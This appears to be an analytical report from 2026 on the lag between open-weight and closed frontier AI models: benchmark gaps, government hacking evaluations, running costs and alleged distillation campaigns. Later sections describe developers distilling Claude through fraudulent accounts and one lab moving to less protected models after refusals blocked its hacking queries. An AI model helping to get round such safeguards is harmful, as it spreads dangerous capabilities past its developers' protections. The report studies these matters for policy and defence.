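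*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at the difficulty where V4 Pro would solve half.

### Why public tests make followers look closer

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind the frontier, on a par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI didn't find those scores false, and it reproduced one of them to check its own setup. CAISI's results differed from DeepSeek's mainly because of the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, Opus 4.6 91% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44%, 60% and 78%.

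Public tests can make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because developers can train a model on the test questions or on new ones that closely resemble them. Many public tests have also become too easy. If every leading model scores above 90% on a high-school mathematics test, the test can't show how far apart they are on harder problems. Adding more easy tests to a comparison would make the models look more alike even if no developer cheated.

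A broader comparison in the first half of 2026 covered 17 benchmarks and about 110 score thresholds, usually set five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured how long after the first closed model passed it the first open model did too. The lag was roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months on the nine public ones.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. The first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because benchmarks usually include more of them than open models. Researchers also tend to run open models through outside hosts to keep their test questions private, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled.

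The choice of tests mattered even more for Kimi K3 in July 2026. scaling01 estimated its lag at about six weeks on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of those benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

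K3 nevertheless persuaded some observers that China had drawn level with the United States. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". That claim is fair for K3's programming scores, but the evidence doesn't support it for general ability.

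### Hacking ability

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. The easiest 18 needed technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

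AISI also gave the models a much longer task, attacking a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

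Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about 72% of attempts, while a model that manages 97% would finish in about 38%. This widens the gap in scores but doesn't by itself lengthen the lag in months, because a follower that is as reliable at each step as an older closed model should finish the whole attack equally often. If followers trail by more months on long tasks than on short ones, they must also be worse at something that short tasks barely test, such as sticking to a plan or recovering from mistakes.

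AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long operation. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Mozilla did not find a longer lag when it analyzed METR's data, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time. Open models trailed by about 4.4 months in that analysis.

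UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 might have done much worse against a well-run company.

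The difference was sharper on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious attacks let the intruder run any code on the target. The strongest closed models built one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 built none. K3's higher overall score would therefore be of little help to someone who needs such an attack.

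The security company Irregular tested K3 on another set of long tasks. No publicly evaluated model could solve any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and K3 solved some a few months later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that K3 lacked reliability and efficiency over long operations more than it lacked basic security knowledge.

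Open models can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking, but overall it matched only GPT-5.2, which was six months older. For its successor, GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a hacking lag of six to seven months in October 2026. That figure comes from Epoch AI's cyber index, for which Epoch AI originally gathered about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of building attacks. In August, GLM-5.3's developer had claimed that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, as reported in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Both can be true, because a model can lead on one benchmark and still trail on the index as a whole.

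| Source | Open models | Tests | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023–2025 | General index | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January–May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, some private | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
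| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis; ECI | 1.5 months; 4.4–5.3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. The shortest comes from an index weighted toward the tasks that followers concentrate on, and the longest comes from one that includes private tests. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also reports a lag of about seven months on a very different ability, working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

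### The models that outsiders can't test

None of these lags includes the time between when a developer finishes a model and when it releases it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it released the related model Fable 5 114 days later. Chinese developers seem to wait much less. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) estimates that Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, and considers this the main reason Chinese developers appear to keep pace. They can keep improving a model during the months when an American company would be testing it.

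The gap between developers is therefore probably several months larger than the gap between their public models. This matters more for judging who leads the race than for estimating how long defenders have to prepare, because defenders gain nothing from a model they haven't heard of. Mythos was an exception, because Anthropic announced it and gave it to selected defenders before any wide release.

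When leading developers hold models back, followers can also seem to catch up shortly before the leaders move ahead again. In July, scaling01 guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that their release would end talk of parity. The autumn releases largely supported this guess. On 1 September, Mozilla put the gap between the best closed and open models at five ECI points. By late October, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra higher, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was more than ten points above K3's preliminary score, or about nine months of progress at the usual pace. A newer open model may have been closer to the leaders.

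### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest argument that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, since old tests become too easy. They then measure how long open models took to match an early leading model of each era. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed ahead from March 2023 to July 2024, about 17 months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, stayed ahead for 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

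Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and the result depends on which model is used as the starting point for each era. For nearly all of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo wasn't OpenAI's best model. Matching the first model of an era is also weak evidence of how close a follower is to the newest one. K3 scored above Fable 5 on the firm's own set of agent benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

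The lag of four to seven months that AISI found is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open models released from January to September 2025. This comparison is more convincing because AISI used a set of short tasks on which it could compare results over time. But the ranges overlap, the newer one is based on two models, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

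Extrapolating a shrinking gap has already failed once. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin didn't take the result very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

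According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can now handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on this kind of forecast.

There are better reasons to expect followers to stay close. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved through further training on a wider range of tasks, so Z.ai didn't need another huge pretraining run. Interconnects reports that American companies sell training tasks to Chinese developers, possibly the same ones leading American laboratories use. And if future models improve by learning from their users, models released sooner will start improving sooner.

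The lag could still grow if the leaders' advantage in computing power widens, or if they speed up their research with models that nobody else can use. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai 16 and Moonshot 14. But most of Anthropic's faster pace comes from one model, Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. Without that model, Anthropic's figure falls to 18.

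The measurements support the claim that open models have trailed closed ones by months, not years, since 2024. They don't show a steady trend toward parity, and a change of a month or two in the lag is smaller than the change that would come from using a different test or matching rule.

It is harder to predict how long open models will take to match an unusually large advance. In July, scaling01 extended the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai and predicted that each would reach Mythos Preview's general ability in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced that model. The trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. If hacking ability follows a similar schedule, defenders will have more than twice as long to prepare as they would with a four-month lag.

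## What it costs to run a capable model

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, anyone can download it, but the number of chips they have limits how much work it can do. One server is enough to ask a model a few dangerous questions, but running a million agents would take whole data centers. The cost of running a model depends on how much memory its weights take up, how many weights it uses per token, how many tokens it needs for a task, and the price of the hardware.

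### Fitting the weights into memory

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored in a 1.56-terabyte file. Holding that file would take 20 accelerators (AI chips) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the text K3 is working on. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes and fit on 18 accelerators. It is larger because some parts of the model use 16 bits per weight and the 4-bit parts need extra numbers to set their scale.

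K3 does much less arithmetic than its size suggests. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model: most of its weights are divided into groups called experts, and only a few experts process each token. According to Moonshot AI, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and about 104 billion weights in all, less than 4% of the total. But all the experts have to stay in memory because different tokens use different ones, as AMD (2026) explains in a guide to running K3 on its chips.

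AMD ran K3 on one server with eight accelerators of about 300 gigabytes each. The weights filled two-thirds of the memory. AMD estimates that a session with the longest text K3 can handle, about a million tokens, would take another 5%. If the server's software needed no memory of its own, the remaining third could hold about six such sessions at once, or more than 200 sessions of 25,000 tokens. Somebody with one server could therefore run a team of agents, but not as many as a large company has employees.

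Renting a server like this is affordable for a short time. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour at its spot rate, a discounted price for capacity that the provider can take back. An afternoon at that rate costs about $250, and a full year about $560,000.

### Why large hosts run models more cheaply

Eight large accelerators can hold K3, but Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to Northflank, another cloud company. A bigger system can serve many more users at once, which makes each answer cheaper.

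To generate a token, the chips have to move weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic itself. A system that generates tokens for many users at the same time can move the weights once for all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Suppose that *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The time to serve them all, in milliseconds, is roughly

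*t* = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*)

The arithmetic takes 1.5 × *B* milliseconds, and moving data takes 869 + 0.5 × *B*. The two happen in parallel, so the slower one determines the total time. Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds goes to moving weights, which takes as long for 100 users as for 800. With 100 users, the rack needs 919 milliseconds, or 9.2 per user. With 870 users, it needs 1,305 milliseconds, or 1.5 per user. A busy host therefore gets about six times as many answers from the same rack, although adding users beyond 870 doesn't increase this further. Real racks are slower than this formula predicts, but a full one still produces cheaper answers than a nearly empty one.

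A group that runs a stolen model in secret can't share the cost with thousands of customers, so it will usually pay more for each answer than a company that sells access to the same model.

### What a task costs

AISI compared the cost of running open and closed models in its hacking tests. It priced a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated company network, and also the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

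| Model | 100-million-token run | Average short task solved by both models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' list prices. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the actual cost may have differed. List prices also include profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If Anthropic's margin is similar to OpenAI's, profit explains a factor of about two, far less than the 71-fold difference between Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro on the long run. V4 Pro's cheaper run also didn't get as far through the network.

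A low price per token saves less if a model needs more tokens to finish a task. V4 Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but only 45 times cheaper per solved task, so it may have used more tokens per task. scaling01 thinks K3 also reasons less efficiently than the leading American models.

Agents use especially many tokens because they keep rereading their instructions and earlier work. On the marketplace OpenRouter, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). A host can store the processed text so the model doesn't have to process it again at every step, which saves computation but takes up memory.

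### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper to use

The price per token at a fixed level of performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. That is a factor of at least 3.3 per year, though the rate varied a lot between tasks. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Stewart reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was still falling, and faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology had.

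Costs can fall much more in individual cases. A few months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek-R1 rivaled it at a thirtieth of the cost, by Epoch AI's estimate. Five months after Opus 4.5, V4 Pro matched it on AISI's short hacking tasks at one forty-fifth of the price per task. These examples exaggerate the technical progress because they compare a leader's price, which may include a large profit, with the price of a competitor trying to win customers. But a user who only wants the task done benefits from the lower price whatever the reason for it.

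### What fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months on benchmarks. The finding, as quoted by the reference site Longterm Wiki, covered models with up to 40 billion weights running on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

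In a 2026 blog post, the investor Tunguz claimed that home users are even closer to the frontier. He wrote that people could run a model on a laptop within three to four months of the release of a frontier model with similar performance, and on a phone after 23 months. His phone example is Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which he says matches GPT-4o. His comparison uses only HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence about general ability. The laptop figure is hard to believe because the best open models of any size trailed the frontier by about four months in early 2026, and many of them were far too large for a laptop.

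The lag for home computers has probably grown since 2025, at least for the most advanced abilities. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 40 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes, and K3's file is 78 times as large. scaling01's trend suggests that even the largest Chinese models won't match Mythos Preview's general ability until March 2027. For the one-year lag to hold, a model small enough for a home computer would have to match it by April 2027, only weeks later, which seems unlikely. Agents also need memory for long texts, and a graphics card has little left after loading the weights.

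This gives defenders some extra time against attackers who insist on using their own computers, but not against those willing to rent a server.

### When ability depends on spending

A reasoning model often gives better answers if it can work for longer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this could change who benefits from a released or stolen model. He cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. The gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold.

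When the Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through possible moves, its estimated rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without the search, the same weights had a rating of 3,055. Somebody with the weights who couldn't afford the search would have had a professional-level player instead of a superhuman one.

If the best language models needed a hundred times as much inference to do their best work, a thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for the inference. The developer could run only 1% as many copies on its existing chips. Ord concludes that stealing weights would become somewhat less attractive, and open-weight models somewhat less useful and less dangerous. Richer users would get better results from the same model. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the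 president and a bum drink the same Coke. He thinks AI no longer works that way, and points out that OpenAI charges ten times as much for its top tier.

Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few good answers, such as instructions for obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, because they don't have to run the model at scale. If extra inference can make up for weaker training, more of the models already available to them may become good enough. Heavier inference would then make large-scale misuse more expensive, but could make small-scale misuse possible sooner.

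Current prices make this exception quite broad. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. That is too much for a casual vandal, but a criminal gang could easily afford it. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* grants that inference costs so little that the expense would hardly matter if the tasks models can do today were catastrophically dangerous.

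Falling prices also weaken the protection that high inference costs provide. Suppose a dangerous project needs $1 million of inference when it first becomes possible. If the price falls 3.3-fold each year, someone with $10,000 can afford it after about 3.9 years. If the price falls tenfold each year, they can afford it after two years. This delay helps defenders, but it exists only for projects that are expensive to begin with.

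Wealth remains an advantage for longer when groups are competing. A company with $10 million can buy a thousand times as much inference as a group with $10,000, however cheap inference gets. If both are searching the same software for flaws, the company may find most of them first. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether the richer side is defending or attacking.

Ord's argument applies to inference that the user pays for. A developer can also use inference during training, by letting a model reason for a long time and then training a new model to give equally good answers right away. AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this cycle, which is why it played at a professional level even without search. Anyone who gets the weights of such a model benefits from the inference used in training without paying for it. As of 2025, Ord had seen no company repeat the cycle successfully with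 language models, but if one did, stolen or published weights would become more valuable.

### How much work the world's chips can do

The users with the most chips will be the most capable, and there will soon be a great many chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents those chips could run. It starts from the amount of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI accelerators, that manufacturers should ship from 2025 through 2027. It then calculates how many accelerators this memory could supply and multiplies that by the number of agents each could run at once. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents running on today's best models. Working day and night, they would put in as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

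The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing power per agent. These estimates measure hours of work, not its quality, and slow construction of data centers could delay the chips' use. Still, the difference between 171 million and 1.9 billion suggests that an efficient open model could be very valuable to someone with a lot of hardware, even if it isn't the best model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. When a Chinese company publishes a model, American companies may therefore be able to run far more copies of it than its developer can.

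A memory shortage is increasing this advantage for now. According to Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional?*, prices began to rise in autumn 2025, when the manufacturer Micron raised its prices by 30%. That October, OpenAI alone reportedly planned to take up to 40% of the world's supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Epoch AI reports that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. It also estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. Small buyers without long-term contracts are likely to have the most trouble getting memory.

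The supply of inference is growing quickly, but demand may be growing faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold per year, while the number of tokens people and agents used was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it mixes large models with small ones. Agents strain the supply most because their requests are long. Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million when each request contained 128,000 tokens. Newer chips are increasing the capacity for running agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

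Epoch AI expects the price of using the largest models to rise if demand keeps outrunning supply. Ordinary users would move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's frontier models soon. This supports Ord's view that access will become less equal, at least for the newest abilities. But a shortage would do little to stop someone who needs a capable model for one afternoon. If the price of renting a server for K3 doubled, the afternoon would cost about $500 instead of $250.

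## Whether copying and theft can be stopped

Open-weight models trail the frontier by less than one would expect given their developers' smaller budgets, and distillation may be part of the reason. A developer that is behind could also steal a stronger model's weights. The public record contains many alleged cases of large-scale distillation but very few confirmed thefts.

### What one model can learn from another

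In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions and tasks to a stronger model (the *teacher*) and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It throws out the bad answers, then fine-tunes its own model (the *student*) to predict the rest token by token. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes this as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance.

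The student's developer saves money because it doesn't have to search for good answers. If a model trained by reinforcement solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about a thousand attempts to find one success to learn from. A teacher that solves half of these problems provides a worked solution about every two attempts. The teacher's developer has already paid for the search, including the training methods that failed.

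Distillation works best for skills that a written answer shows in full, such as the steps of a calculation, and less well for factual knowledge, since a collection of answers covers only a small part of the teacher's knowledge. Long tasks are also hard to distill, because a student trained only on the teacher's successful work gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Epoch AI therefore expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, in which the model learns by trial and error. A stronger model can also help with this training by writing practice tasks and grading the student's attempts.

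### How much it saves

When DeepSeek released R1, it also distilled the model into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
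| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept most of R1's ability, even though R1 has far more weights in total. The smallest did fairly well on MATH but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

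Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the students reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. It is hard to draw a general figure from two estimates that differ so much, so Epoch AI also looked at models that did well on a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

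Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold gain on these comparisons, though it calls the evidence "shoddy". The saving was in training data for Olmo 3 and in the number of weights for GPT-5-mini, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen students before DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers, so their scores don't show that anyone could build a model from answers alone. DeepSeek could also read all of R1's reasoning, whereas a rival using a hosted service often gets only a summary.

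Distillation is hard to prevent because it takes little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. The first training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model used more than three thousand times as many.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Since Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says it identified them from network addresses and account data, some of which matched particular employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax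 redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long on average, they contained only about 1.2 billion tokens. The February figures are therefore much stronger evidence that distillation helped MiniMax than that it helped DeepSeek.

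The accusations soon grew. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the total for Alibaba and gave counts for four other developers.

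| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, some Kimi users were unknowingly using Claude, and their private data went to a company they had not chosen. Researchers would also have good reason to test a model from its published weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the developer's own service might return another model's answers.

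On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and the four companies did not immediately respond, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

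Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind any of these claims, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' agreement makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese research openly describes imitating the reasoning of Western models. That shows interest in the technique but doesn't establish what any particular company did.

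### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made the more specific allegation that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

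Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because pretraining such a large model takes far longer than two weeks. But a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, which can be much shorter. Fable had also been available before 12 June, when the US government shut it off.

Other researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses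 top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Anthropic's September account supports only part of what Kratsios alleged. In it, Anthropic says Moonshot collected answers mostly from Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it mentions was by Z.ai. The public evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it learned from Fable.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so far behind at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible, since closed models refuse many hacking requests, and a model trained on their outputs would see few good examples. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had done less training on hacking tasks.

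### The objection that everyone distills

China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accuses Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and that leading developers routinely distill their own models, and the signers of the July industry letter defended it. Critics enjoyed the irony of Anthropic complaining about copying, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

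The objection works against treating all distillation as theft, but it doesn't excuse fake identities or stolen payment cards, which a company doesn't need when it distills its own model. Whether a developer obtained a model's answers lawfully matters less for predicting how abilities spread, because the student model learns just as much either way. Developers can also distill open-weight models, so even perfect protection of closed models would leave weaker developers free to learn from models a few months behind the frontier.

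Anthropic's main safety concern is that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help someone acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. It hasn't published supporting figures. If Anthropic is right, refusing dangerous questions won't be enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading through distillation, because general reasoning ability also helps with those questions.

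Refusals may still slow down a developer that wants a specific skill. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to collect hacking answers from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Fable's safeguards apparently worked, but Z.ai could find a less protected model to use instead.

### What the countermeasures cost

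Anthropic looks for groups of related accounts, blocks suspicious requests and bans the accounts behind them. It also shares information with other AI companies and cloud providers. These measures have made distillation harder but have not stopped it so far. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to other accounts. It averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over the three months to July.

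Blocking would have to be very thorough to prevent distillation, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI's guess for MiniMax implies about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, a developer needs roughly 520,000 exchanges to collect the 4 billion tokens it takes to distill R1. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million would still have been nearly three times the number needed. A developer that wanted a wider range of skills would need more exchanges, and answers that only summarize the reasoning are worth less. Even so, it is difficult to deny a determined company enough text while selling the same text to millions of customers.

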